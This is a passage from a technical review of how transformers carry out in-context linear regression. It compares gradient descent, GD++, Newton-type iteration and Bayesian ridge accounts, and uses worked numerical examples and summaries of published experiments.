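They call this variant GD++. Along an eigenvector of X'X with eigenvalue λ, the inputs shrink by the factor 1 − γλ, so the eigenvalue in the next layer is λ(1 − γλ)². For the two-pair prompt, γ = 0.2 turns the eigenvalues 2.62 and 0.38 into 0.59 and 0.33. The condition number drops from 6.9 to 1.8, so a single step size works much better for both directions.

In terms of the original inputs, the next layer takes a gradient step with the preconditioner (I − γX'X)², which shortens the step in directions where the gradient is steep. Only later layers can use the altered inputs, so the correction doesn't help a one-layer model.

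### Trained linear-attention models

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might find quite different ones. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on their noiseless ten-dimensional tasks and compared it with the construction, whose step size they chose by a search over 10,000 tasks. On 10,000 validation tasks, they measured the difference between the two models' predictions, then compared the derivatives of those predictions with respect to the query x. For a linear predictor this derivative is the implied weight vector, and they compared both the directions of the two vectors and the distance between them. The models agreed almost perfectly on all three measures.

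This result is a demanding test because one gradient step predicts poorly here. Ten noiseless examples in ten dimensions determine w, so OLS makes no error, while the best single step leaves about half the squared error of always predicting zero. The trained layer therefore made the same errors as gradient descent, which the Bayes-optimal predictor would not make. Later proofs make the match less surprising. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) shows that with standard Gaussian inputs, the lowest-loss layer of this kind takes one gradient step. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) has a similar result for a preconditioned step.

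Two networks can give the same outputs through different computations, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights. They rescaled the trained matrix products to remove an ambiguity in scale that doesn't affect the outputs, then averaged them with the constructed ones. The averaged network had the same loss as both originals, and plots of the rescaled weights showed the same pattern as the construction.

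They next widened and narrowed the range of the inputs without retraining, and the trained layer's loss rose just as the gradient step's did. Doubling the inputs doubles the true answer but multiplies the gradient step's prediction by eight, because that prediction is a sum of terms yᵢ(xᵢ·x) in which all three factors double. A single trained layer was almost certain to match the gradient step on this test, though. Without noise, doubling the inputs doubles every entry of every token, and any linear-attention layer without bias terms then multiplies its output by eight, whatever its weights are, so two layers that agree on the original range must also agree on the others.

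In more demanding tests, von Oswald and colleagues drew inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions that the layer had not seen in training, and it still behaved much like gradient descent. They also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had learned to make only one update. Both the layer and the gradient step diverged with full-size updates, but when each update was scaled down to 75% of its size, both steadily reduced the loss over 50 repetitions, along the same curve.

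The trained layers match gradient descent only when there is enough training data. In experiments that used one fixed batch of tasks instead of drawing new ones, layers trained on very small batches did not align with gradient descent. Alignment was almost perfect with more than 2,048 tasks.

### Where the match weakens with depth

Trained models with more than one layer generally beat plain gradient descent with one step per layer, and as their loss fell below that of gradient descent, they aligned less closely with it. GD++ fits them much better. Von Oswald and colleagues first trained a model that applies the same layer twice. It matched two steps of GD++ on the training distribution and outside it, and averaging its weights with the GD++ construction did not hurt its performance.

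They could also read γ off the trained weights. It was 0.179, 0.099, 0.056 and 0.029 for prompts of 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples. More examples make the eigenvalues of X'X larger, so the correction has to shrink to avoid overshooting. The learned values were slightly below those given by a simple calculation of the best condition number.

The outputs of a model with five separate layers agreed almost perfectly with five steps of GD++ on ordinary prompts, but only after von Oswald and colleagues had fitted a step size and a γ for each layer, ten numbers in all. The match was worse far from the training distribution. Averaging the weights generally raised the loss and worked for only some training runs. The layers may still be computing GD++, because separate layers can compensate for each other's scaling in ways that a simple correction misses. But the evidence from the weights, which is strong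 for one layer, mostly doesn't extend beyond the looped models. For a twelve-layer model with four heads and feed-forward networks, they report behaviour that closely resembles GD++.

Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, prove that every linear-attention layer can be read as updating the weight vector of a hidden regression problem by some form of preconditioned gradient descent. This follows from the architecture, so the label "gradient descent" in this broad sense would also fit a badly trained model. *Context Collapse* (2026) uses a narrower version, in which many entries of the weight matrices are zero. Von Oswald and colleagues add the training result that two numbers per layer were enough to describe the learned predictions closely.

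### Softmax attention and separate tokens

Standard transformers differ from these models in several ways, most of which make the match with gradient descent worse. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head could not reach the loss of one gradient step. For small z, exp(z) is roughly 1 + z. The z supplies the dot product that the construction needs, but the 1 adds an unwanted average of all the answers. A second head can subtract this average. When the researchers trained a layer with two heads, its loss fell sharply, and its weights showed roughly this arrangement, with unwanted entries in the two heads' matrices that were nearly equal and opposite and so cancelled. The layer still didn't quite reach the loss of gradient descent.

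Layer normalisation, which standard transformers use to rescale each token's vector, also reduced accuracy and alignment. It probably discards information about the size of the inputs and answers. However, the normalised models did better than gradient descent on inputs much larger than those in training.

Most other studies put xᵢ and yᵢ in separate tokens, which linear attention cannot pair up so easily. Von Oswald and colleagues give weights for a first layer that copies each yᵢ into the token of its xᵢ, so that the second layer can take a gradient step. When they trained a two-layer model on separate tokens, it matched one step of gradient descent rather than two. Just before its loss fell to the level of one step, the first layer's output for each token came to depend strongly on the next token and on no other, as copying would require. They could train this model only with softmax in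 the first layer. These findings may explain why Akyürek and colleagues' one-layer models, which used softmax and separate tokens, resembled a gradient step only loosely.

Feed-forward networks extend the account beyond linear functions. If such a network first turns x into features m(x), an attention layer can take a gradient step on a linear model of those features. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a transformer of this form on sine waves with varying amplitude and phase. Its predictions closely followed those of a feature network trained so that one gradient step on its output layer would work well.

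### Constructions from copying, multiplication and division

Akyürek and colleagues took the standard decoder as given and asked which algorithms it could run. Their proof treats the residual stream as memory and builds a few operations, each of which fits into one layer:

- **Copying** moves numbers from an earlier token to a later one. Position codes serve as keys and queries, and a very large query makes softmax put almost all its weight on a single token.
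- **Linear combination** adds up stored numbers with fixed coefficients.
- **Multiplication** uses the curvature of GeLU, the non-linear function in the feed-forward network. For small a and b, √(π/2)·(GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b)) is close to ab. With a = b = 0.1 it gives 0.0099 instead of 0.01.
- **Division** uses layer normalisation, which divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries. If the largest entries are big multiples of c and −c, the other entries come out divided by |c|, up to a known constant.

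To take a gradient step on one example, the network copies x₁ into the token of y₁, computes w·x₁, subtracts y₁ and multiplies the result by x₁. It then adds the gradient of the ridge penalty and subtracts the total from w. To predict, it copies the new w into the query's token and takes the dot product with x. Unlike von Oswald and colleagues' construction, this one writes out the weight vector explicitly. One step takes a constant number of layers, and the width grows in proportion to d.

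The other program computes ridge regression exactly, without gradient descent. The difficulty is to invert A = X'X + λI, where λ is now the penalty. Each example adds one matrix xx' to A, and the Sherman–Morrison formula updates the inverse after such an addition:

(A + xx')⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹xx'A⁻¹ / (1 + x'A⁻¹x)

Each Sherman–Morrison update uses only multiplication, subtraction and division by one number. For the two-pair prompt with λ = 0.25, the starting inverse is 4I. Updating on the first input, (1, 0), reduces the first diagonal entry from 4 to 0.8 and leaves the other at 4. For the second input, (1, 1), A⁻¹x is (0.8, 4) and the divisor is 5.8. The first column of the updated inverse is (0.690, −0.552), which is also the ridge estimate because X'y = (1, 0). Unlike the two gradient steps, the Sherman–Morrison updates would be exact on any other prompt too.

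Akyürek and colleagues prove the theorem for a single update and note that stacking layers handles more examples. They say the proofs bound what a transformer needs to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm. The gradient program takes nine operations for one example, so running it through a prompt of 40 examples would take more than 300 layers, but their main trained model had 16. The ridge program needs about 235 numbers per token when d = 8, but trained models with a width of 16 came close to ridge regression. The trained models therefore cannot be running these programs as written. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction is a better candidate for what a trained network computes, partly because one layer processes all the examples at once.

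### Several algorithms in one model

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, prove error bounds for many gradient steps and cover a wider range of algorithms. They replace softmax with ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, and store the current estimate ŵ in every token. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the dot product compares two inputs and the value contains the answer. In this one, the dot product computes the residual ŵ·xᵢ − yᵢ and the value contains xᵢ, so their product is example i's contribution to the gradient. ReLU would remove the negative residuals, but a second head can supply them.

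With this design, L + 1 layers approximate L gradient steps on any convex loss whose derivative can be approximated by a sum of ReLUs. Small errors in each layer add up linearly in L rather than compounding. For ridge regression, the number of layers is about 2κ ln(B/ε), where κ is the condition number of X'X + λI, ε is the permitted error and B is the largest prediction the theorem allows. The penalised condition number of the two-pair prompt is 4.5, so the theorem's worst-case guarantee requires 64 layers to reduce the error to a thousandth of B. Gradient descent does need more layers as κ grows, however, and Newton-type constructions avoid most of that increase.

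Lasso, the method for sparse problems, penalises the absolute size of each weight. Bai and colleagues handle it by using the feed-forward network to shrink the weights after each gradient step. They also cover logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no answer. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) has since extended the gradient account of logistic regression, using softmax attention.

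The more original part of Bai and colleagues' work shows how one network can choose between algorithms. In one construction, the network runs several algorithms on some of the examples, then uses three more layers to select or blend those with the lowest error on the rest. In another, a single attention layer with six heads first checks whether every answer is 0 or 1. Later layers run logistic regression if so and least squares if not.

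Bai and colleagues apply the first construction to prompts whose noise level varies. Each noise level has its own best ridge penalty, and the Bayes-optimal predictor averages the corresponding ridge estimates using weights that depend on the prompt in a complicated way. They prove that choosing a penalty by its error on held-out examples is nearly as accurate when there are many examples and dimensions. The gap in expected loss shrinks at least as fast as the cube root of (ln K)/N, where K is the number of noise levels and N the number of examples.

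In their experiments, one 12-layer model trained on a mixture of noise levels approached the Bayes-optimal error at noise standard deviations of both 0.1 and 0.5, which call for ridge penalties of 0.2 and 5 in their 20-dimensional tasks. Models trained at only one of the two levels did worse at the other. Vladymyrov and colleagues also trained linear transformers on mixed noise. They analyzed the learned algorithm and describe it as a form of gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps, and with rescaling that depends on the noise.

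Bai and colleagues' result shows that one model can adapt its penalty to the prompt, but not how. A network that weighted the ridge estimates by their posterior probabilities and averaged them would have nearly the same error on long prompts as one that tested the estimates on held-out examples. The difference should be largest on short prompts, where holding out even a few examples makes each ridge estimate noticeably worse.

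## The case for faster iterative methods in deep transformers

One gradient step per layer converges too slowly to explain the accuracy of the deeper models. In Garg and colleagues' set-up, 40 examples in 20 dimensions typically give X'X a condition number of roughly 30. Twelve gradient steps at the best fixed step size would leave almost half the error along the direction that the examples constrain least, yet their 12-layer transformer made almost no error on such prompts. In 2023, Fu and colleagues proposed that deep transformers learn something closer to Newton's iteration.

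### Newton's iteration

Write S for X'X. Newton's iteration keeps an estimate M of the inverse of S and improves it by the rule

Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ

The estimate of the weight vector after k iterations is MₖX'y. The rule inverts a matrix using only multiplication and subtraction, which suits attention.

If S is a single number, the relative error of the estimate is 1 − SMₖ, and the rule squares it:

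1 − SMₖ₊₁ = 1 − 2SMₖ + (SMₖ)² = (1 − SMₖ)²

Suppose S = 2, whose inverse is 0.5, and the starting estimate is M₀ = 0.3. If X'y = 1, the correct weight is also 0.5. Gradient descent from zero with step size 0.3 reaches 0.3 after one step. The table shows both methods from that point.

| Further steps | Newton estimate | Relative error | Gradient descent estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
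| 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.4872 | 0.0256 | 0.468 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.4997 | 0.0007 | 0.4872 | 0.0256 |

Gradient descent multiplies its error by 0.4 at each step, so it needs seven further steps to reach the error that Newton's iteration reaches in three. The same relation holds exactly for matrices, because each eigenvalue of S follows its own sequence. Starting from M₀ = αI, k Newton iterations give the same weight vector as 2ᵏ gradient steps of size α from zero.

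Newton's iteration starts slowly when the condition number κ is large. Each iteration squares the relative error, which begins at about 1 − 1/κ along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, and squaring a number so close to 1 hardly changes it. After about log₂κ iterations the error is well below 1, and further squaring shrinks it rapidly. The number of iterations needed to reach a target error ε grows like log κ + log log(1/ε), compared with κ log(1/ε) for gradient descent. Tightening the target from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² doubles the number of gradient steps but adds only about one Newton iteration.

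### Matching layers to iterations

Fu and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers and 8 heads on noiseless 20-dimensional tasks with up to 40 examples. To get a prediction from each layer, they froze the network and trained a new linear readout on that layer's vectors. They then looked for the number of Newton iterations, or of gradient steps, whose errors across a prompt had the highest cosine similarity to the errors of the layer's predictions. They found the same trends when they compared implied weight vectors.

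The predictions improved with depth. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer matched about three more Newton iterations than the one before, while the number of gradient steps needed to match each layer grew exponentially. Some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The last few layers essentially computed the OLS solution, which Newton's iteration also converges to.

The next test used inputs with very unequal variances: 100 along half of the directions and 1 along the other half. The directions changed at random from prompt to prompt, so no fixed preconditioner could correct for them. The transformer's accuracy still matched 21 Newton iterations, as it had on ordinary inputs, whereas gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. (By the doubling rule, 21 iterations should be worth two million steps. But Fu and colleagues start from M₀ = αS, which makes the initial error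 along the weakest direction about 1 − 1/κ² and so roughly doubles the slow phase.)

They also trained a ten-layer LSTM in the same way. Its predictions did not improve with depth, and a readout on the first layer did as well as the whole network. The LSTM was only about as accurate as five Newton iterations, and its errors were closest to those of online gradient descent, which updates the estimate on one example at a time.

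| Similarity of errors | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's iteration | 0.991 | 0.920 |
| Gradient descent | 0.957 | 0.916 |
| Online gradient descent | 0.806 | 0.954 |

The LSTM fitted recent examples better than early ones, as online gradient descent does. Fu and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's limited memory forces it to learn this way, whereas a transformer can attend to every earlier example.

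### How much the match supports

The linear trend for Newton's iteration and the exponential trend for gradient descent are nearly the same finding. Three more Newton iterations have about the same effect as multiplying the number of gradient steps by eight, so a model that matches the first trend will also show the second. The experiment therefore establishes the speed of convergence.

The similarity scores themselves are weaker evidence. On noiseless prompts the errors almost vanish after 20 examples, so the shorter prompts dominate the comparison. OLS also makes errors on those shorter prompts, and any method approaching OLS will share most of them. This may be why gradient descent still scores 0.957.

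The new readouts are a further complication because a linear readout can combine partial results in a way that the later layers never do, and it is trained to find the combination that predicts best. The gradient descent baseline had a fixed step size and no such readout. A linear readout could not run Newton's iteration by itself, since it can't multiply two parts of a vector together. The LSTM is a partial control, because its layers did not look like successive iterations even with new readouts.

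Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, avoided this problem by training separate transformers of different depths end to end. As in the earlier study, accuracy at first improved faster with depth than gradient descent improves with steps. But it improved little between 32 and 64 layers and levelled off far short of the precision gradient descent reached.

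Fu and colleagues also found a similar linear trend for BFGS, which builds up an estimate of the inverse from successive gradients. Conjugate gradient and a limited-memory version of BFGS, which use less information about curvature, converged more slowly than the transformer. They therefore claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method, one that corrects for curvature as Newton's method does.

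### Building Newton's iteration into layers

Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer can run Newton's iteration. In their construction, the token for xₜ stores both xₜ and Mxₜ, so the matrix M never has to appear in full. An attention layer compares xₜ with each stored vector Mxⱼ and adds up those vectors, weighted by the dot products:

Σⱼ (Mxⱼ)(Mxⱼ·xₜ) = MSMxₜ

The layer subtracts half of MSMxₜ from Mxₜ, and the feed-forward network doubles the result. This gives (2M − MSM)xₜ, which is one Newton iteration applied to xₜ. Three layers at the start set up M₀ and five at the end produce the prediction, so k iterations take k + 8 layers.

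A 12-layer network could fit only four iterations of this program, but the trained model matched 21, so it must be doing something else, even if it converges at the same kind of rate. The theorem's width requirement, which grows in proportion to the dimension, fits the experiments better. One-head models matched OLS on 20-dimensional tasks at widths of 32 and 64 but failed at smaller widths.

Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, give a construction that runs T iterations of Newton's method with only 3 + T layers of linear attention. They point out that the faster method needs more memory. Gradient descent can update a weight vector directly, while their construction has to store intermediate matrices and needs a width of 4d + 3.

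They also give a reason a layer might do more than one iteration's work. Starting from a symmetric matrix, a linear-attention layer multiplies three copies of its input, so it can triple the highest power of the matrix. Newton's iteration only doubles that power and adds one. A third-order version of the method, which cubes the error at each iteration, raises the power faster than either.

| Highest power after | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
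|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's iteration | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Linear attention | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Third-order version | 5 | 17 | 53 |

Giannou and colleagues trained linear-attention models on ten-dimensional tasks with 50 examples, and the models behaved as expected from this count. On inputs within the training range, their predictions lay between those of the second-order and third-order methods. Performance barely improved beyond four layers, which the researchers attribute to training difficulties.

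By the same count, a linear-attention layer can exactly express at most about 1.6 Newton iterations (the base-2 logarithm of 3), fewer than Fu and colleagues' three per layer. The softmax and feed-forward networks in their model could explain the difference, as could the fact that a lower power can sometimes approximate a higher one well. The matching experiments don't show which of these does.

The approach extends to logistic regression, where Newton's method has to invert a new matrix at every step. Giannou and colleagues' construction uses at least 11 layers for each step, but the transformers they trained approximated the method with far fewer.

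### GD++ at Newton's speed

A transformer that converges quickly may still be using a form of gradient descent. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that GD++, which corrects the inputs between gradient steps, can also reach a target error ε in a number of layers that grows like log κ + log log(1/ε).

The singular values of X, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of X'X, make the reason clear. A GD++ layer changes a singular value s to s(1 − γs²). Suppose that γ is one third of 1/s² for the largest singular value, and rescale the inputs after each layer so that the largest stays at 1. The rule is then

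s → s(3 − s²)/2

A very small singular value grows by a factor of about 1.5 per layer, which gives the log κ term. Once a singular value is within a small gap δ of 1, the next layer shrinks the gap to about 1.5δ², and this squaring gives the log log(1/ε) term. For the two-pair prompt used earlier, the condition number of X'X falls from 6.9 to 3.4, 1.8, 1.2, 1.03 and 1.0005 over five layers. The earlier example reached 1.8 in one layer because γ = 0.2 happened to suit that prompt. When all the singular values are equal, a single gradient step of the right size gives the OLS solution.

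Fu and colleagues acknowledge the result in a footnote and take it as support for their claim about second-order rates. GD++ and Newton's iteration have the same rates but are different procedures. GD++ changes the inputs while adding up gradient steps, whereas Newton's iteration refines an estimate of the inverse. The two generally give different predictions before they converge, so telling them apart requires comparing those predictions or examining the weights.

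Neither procedure is enough when the noise level varies between prompts. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear transformers on ten-dimensional tasks with 20 examples, drawing the noise's standard deviation uniformly between zero and a maximum. Models restricted to GD++ did about as well as ridge regression with one fixed penalty. Unrestricted models with five or more layers matched or beat ridge regression with a separate, carefully tuned noise estimate for each prompt. Restricting the weight matrices to be diagonal made little difference here, which allowed the researchers to analyse the extra terms:

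- One term multiplies every answer by a factor that falls as the sum of squared answers rises. Noisy prompts tend to have larger answers, so their estimates shrink more, much as they would under a larger ridge penalty.
- Another changes the inputs in a way that shortens the next gradient step when OLS leaves large residuals. This resembles stopping gradient descent early on noisy data.

### Reading the update rule from the weights

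The strongest evidence about what trained multi-layer transformers compute comes from *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues, 2025). Lutz and colleagues trained linear transformers to fill in a missing block D of a matrix from three visible blocks, A, B and C. Regression is a special case in which A holds the example inputs, B their answers, C the query and D the unknown answer.

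They then simplified the trained weights step by step, checking that performance survived. Cutting eight heads per layer to one had little effect. The products of the weight matrices turned out to be almost diagonal, with only three numbers that varied from layer to layer. Written out, each layer computes

A ← A − ηρAA'A,  B ← B − ηρBA'A
C ← C − γρAA'C,  D ← D − γρBA'C

where ρ is one over the square of A's largest singular value, η is about 1 and γ about 1.9. The updates to A and C even out the singular values, the update to B keeps the answers consistent with the changed inputs, and D accumulates the prediction with its sign flipped. The extracted rule reproduced the activations of the trained network closely at each of the four layers compared, averaged over ten training runs. The same rule appeared when each head could see only part of the data and when the attention matrices had a low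 rank.

When one number is missing, this method is GD++. Von Oswald and colleagues had matched a five-layer model's outputs to GD++, but they could convincingly confirm the match in the weights only for shallower or looped models. The newer study fills this important gap, at least for linear attention.

Lutz and colleagues nevertheless reject the name. They argue that training never gives the network a weight vector to optimise, and that the rule is closer to a Newton-type method for evening out singular values, combined with a direct prediction. But both sides agree on the formulas, and the name doesn't affect what the network predicts.

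The proof of second-order convergence calls for more caution. It sets η = 1/3 and γ = 1, which are not the learned values. With η = 1/3, each layer raises the ratio of small singular values to the largest by at most a factor of 1.5. The training matrices typically have a thousandfold spread in singular values, which would take about 17 layers to even out. The theorem describes what the rule can do given enough layers, but on such matrices a network with these constants and only a few layers would stop before the errors begin to square.

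### Division and momentum

Small networks can also avoid iteration. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) studies straight lines with an intercept and a slope, where least squares requires only a division by the variance of the inputs, which layer normalisation can supply. In two of ten trained two-layer networks, the scale factor in the second layer's normalisation had a correlation above 0.9 with one over the variance. The most accurate network had a correlation of only 0.51, so it probably used some other method. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026), masks the query so that it cannot distort the averages, and again reports a trained network that uses the division. In higher dimensions, however, inverting S takes more than one division.

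Training can also find a faster method that remains first-order. Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, analyse a single linear-attention layer that writes out a new estimate of w at each step and reads its earlier estimates back. They first train it to copy gradient descent, then to predict the true w. With some weights frozen, they prove that it comes to approximate the heavy-ball method:

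wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − αₜ(Swₜ − X'y) + βₜ(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

The last term adds momentum, and with well-chosen coefficients the number of steps grows with the square root of the condition number. The training data contained no heavy-ball examples. The model could not have reached the speed of Newton's method in this set-up, because the example inputs stay fixed and each step multiplies the current estimate by S only once. A stack of linear-attention layers can change the inputs, so the highest power of S it can compute grows exponentially with depth.

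## Whether the Bayesian and algorithmic accounts exclude each other

Gradient descent, GD++ and Newton's iteration work differently, but with enough layers they can all reach the same prediction, and that prediction can be the Bayes-optimal one. Evidence for one of these procedures therefore need not count against the Bayesian account. Whether it does depends on which of these claims a researcher is making:

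- **Output claim:** on a stated set of prompts, the network's predictions equal those of the Bayes-optimal predictor for a stated prior.
- **Procedure claim:** the network's layers carry out the steps of a named method, such as gradient descent on the prompt's squared error.
- **Posterior claim:** the network's activations represent the posterior over w, including how uncertain it is, and the network uses this representation to make its prediction.

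The phrase "performs Bayesian inference" can mean either the output claim or the posterior claim. The argument from the training loss supports only the output claim.

### What a network computes and how

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished several levels at which one can explain an information-processing system, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply them to AI in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that approximate this solution, and the implementation level covers how weights and units realise them. The output claim belongs to the computational level, and the procedure and posterior claims belong to the algorithmic level.

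Marr used the example of a cash register. The total doesn't depend on the order of the items because addition doesn't depend on order, so we can't infer from this how the machine adds. The posterior over w doesn't depend on the order of the examples either. Panwar and colleagues found that their transformer's performance on linear regression stayed the same when they reordered the examples. This is consistent with the Bayesian claim about outputs, but also with gradient steps on all the examples at once, which don't depend on order either.

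Papers use the word "algorithm" both for what a network computes and for how it computes it, which causes some confusion. Akyürek and colleagues also use Marr's levels, and they place their comparison with OLS and ridge regression at the computational level, even though the question in their title is which learning algorithm the network uses. That placement makes sense because "ridge regression" specifies an answer but not how to compute it. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026), however, groups both kinds of result under "algorithmic perspectives". Its list includes preconditioned gradient descent, which is a procedure, and a trained softmax transformer that performs ridge regression over features shared between tasks.

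Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, distinguish between accounts of what strategy a transformer follows, when it follows it, and how it carries it out. Their own model averages the memorising and generalising predictors, and it predicts a transformer's outputs throughout training. Because it does this without access to the weights, its success cannot show which procedure produces those outputs.

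### Which claims conflict

Both accounts can be true, because a transformer can approach Bayes-optimal predictions by running an algorithm such as gradient descent. Bai and colleagues prove this for regression with weight vectors drawn from a Gaussian prior. Their transformer runs gradient descent on the ridge loss, and its expected loss comes within ε of the Bayes-optimal loss. The number of layers it needs grows only logarithmically in 1/ε, provided the prompt has at least a tenth as many examples as dimensions and enough examples for the chosen ε.

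All three claims hold for Akyürek and colleagues' other construction, which stores the inverse of X'X + σ²I, updates it one example at a time, and uses it to compute the prediction. With prior variance 1, the posterior covariance is σ² times that inverse. For the earlier two-pair prompt with σ² = 0.25, the posterior variances of the two weights are 0.172 and 0.310, and their covariance is −0.138. Gradient descent on the ridge loss converges to the same posterior mean, (0.690, −0.552), without computing the covariance.

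*Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* combines the two accounts. Its network outputs a posterior mean and a covariance, and the training loss depends on the accuracy of both. The Bayesian account defines the training target, and the paper proves that a transformer can reach this target by constructing one from iterative steps. The proof does not show that the trained network takes those steps.

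Some claims do conflict:

- An output claim conflicts with any procedure that ends at a different prediction. Ridge regression and one gradient step disagree on most prompts. The memorising predictor conflicts with any fixed schedule of gradient steps from zero, because its estimate is not linear in the answers.
- Two output claims conflict when their priors give different posterior means on the prompts in question.
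- Two procedure claims can conflict over the intermediate layers even when the final predictions agree.
- The posterior claim conflicts with procedures that compute only a point estimate. If the represented posterior is exact and the network reads it correctly, the posterior claim also implies the output claim. A failed output claim therefore counts against it, but a successful one does not establish it, since squared error rewards only the mean.

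Bai and colleagues propose that a network selects an algorithm for each prompt, while Panwar and colleagues propose that it averages over the kinds of task. These accounts need not conflict, because a network could compute that average by running several algorithms in parallel and weighting their results. It would contradict the Bayesian formula only if it used one algorithm's result and ignored the others.

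### Shrinkage in ridge regression and gradient descent

Ridge regression and gradient descent can be compared exactly along each eigenvector of X'X. Let λ be its eigenvalue, and let the prior variance be 1. The component of X'y along this direction is λ times the OLS estimate. Ridge divides that component by λ + σ², so it keeps the fraction

λ/(λ + σ²)

of the OLS estimate. Gradient descent starts at zero, and each step of size η multiplies the remaining distance to OLS by 1 − ηλ. After k steps it has kept the fraction

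1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

The table gives these fractions for σ² = 0.25 and η = 0.2.

| Eigenvalue λ | Ridge | 7 gradient steps | 20 gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Seven steps almost match ridge at λ = 1. At smaller eigenvalues they shrink the estimate too much, and at λ = 4 they hardly shrink it. The seven-step and ridge curves cross only once, near λ = 1.05. Twenty steps come closer to ridge at λ = 0.1 but are much too close to OLS at λ = 1.

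No other choice of k and η removes the mismatch. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, study gradient descent with infinitely small steps and point out that no stopping time makes its shrinkage equal to ridge's at every eigenvalue. A similar limit applies to k ordinary steps, even if each has its own size. Setting the two shrinkage fractions equal and multiplying by λ + σ² gives a polynomial equation of degree k + 1. One of its roots is λ = 0, so gradient descent and ridge can agree at no more than k positive eigenvalues.

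### When early stopping imitates a prior

Stopped gradient descent is still equivalent to a kind of ridge regression. Ali and colleagues prove that, if η is below one over the largest eigenvalue, k steps from zero exactly solve a penalised least-squares problem with a separate penalty for each eigenvector. In the notation used here, that penalty is

λ / ((1 − ηλ)⁻ᵏ − 1)

For seven steps, the penalty is 0.58 at λ = 0.25, 0.27 at λ = 1 and 0.00005 at λ = 4. With noise variance 0.25, a Bayesian would use these penalties if the prior variances in those directions were 0.43, 0.94 and about 4,900. The implied prior therefore depends on the inputs in the prompt, whereas a Bayesian fixes the prior before seeing them.

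If every prompt had the same X'X, this objection would disappear, and early stopping would give the exact posterior mean for one fixed Gaussian prior. Early stopping can also approximate the posterior mean under the standard prior, which has equal variance in every direction, when all the eigenvalues are close to a value at which the fractions agree. The regression experiments rarely meet either condition. Each prompt has new random inputs, so the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of X'X change. Causal models also predict at every prompt length, so a fixed schedule has to work for both two examples and forty.

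Even when early stopping doesn't match ridge exactly, it may predict almost as well. Ali and colleagues prove that gradient descent with tiny steps, stopped at the best time, has an expected error at most 1.22 times that of the best ridge estimator, averaged over a prior with equal variance in every direction. At λ = 4, the expected squared error along that direction is 0.0588 for ridge and 0.0625 for seven gradient steps, a difference of about 6%. Error curves are therefore a poor way to distinguish the two methods. Comparing their predictions on the same prompts works better because the comparison doesn't include the noise in the true answers.

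A network could also combine an explicit penalty with early stopping. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) simulates this with 40 examples in 100 dimensions. With no penalty, or with a penalty one fifth of the best size, stopping at the right time gave about the same error as running ridge regression to convergence with the best penalty. The benefit fades when the explicit penalty is too strong, because early stopping generally adds shrinkage and cannot undo it. A ridge penalty that fits a network's outputs may therefore reflect early stopping as well as a prior.

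This may be why Akyürek and colleagues' models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression even on noiseless prompts. The training data had no noise to justify ridge regression's shrinkage, but an iterative method with too few layers to converge would produce something like it. Ku and colleagues recommend using the Bayesian predictor this way, as a benchmark whose failures point to features of the underlying algorithm.

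### Gradient descent as limited Bayesian inference

Panwar and colleagues combine the two accounts by suggesting that small transformers appear to run gradient descent because it may be the best approximation to Bayesian inference that their capacity allows. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) also attributes to them the idea that larger transformers come closer to Bayesian inference because they can take more steps.

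The hypothesis that transformers do in-context regression by gradient descent has strong support for a single linear-attention layer and standard Gaussian inputs, since Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma proved that one gradient step gives the lowest loss in that setting. It fails for deeper models if it refers to plain gradient descent, which trained models with several layers generally outperform. A broader version, that training finds the best iterative method that fits into the available layers, is still plausible.

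The idea that more steps bring the network closer to Bayesian inference also holds only when prompts are noiseless, so that OLS is optimal, or when gradient descent minimizes the ridge loss with the right penalty. With noisy answers and no penalty, gradient descent eventually passes the ridge estimate and continues towards OLS. At λ = 1 in the example, the expected squared error rises from about 0.200 after seven steps to 0.244 after twenty. A deep network that matches ridge on noisy prompts must therefore do more than take many plain gradient steps.

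### What each account predicts

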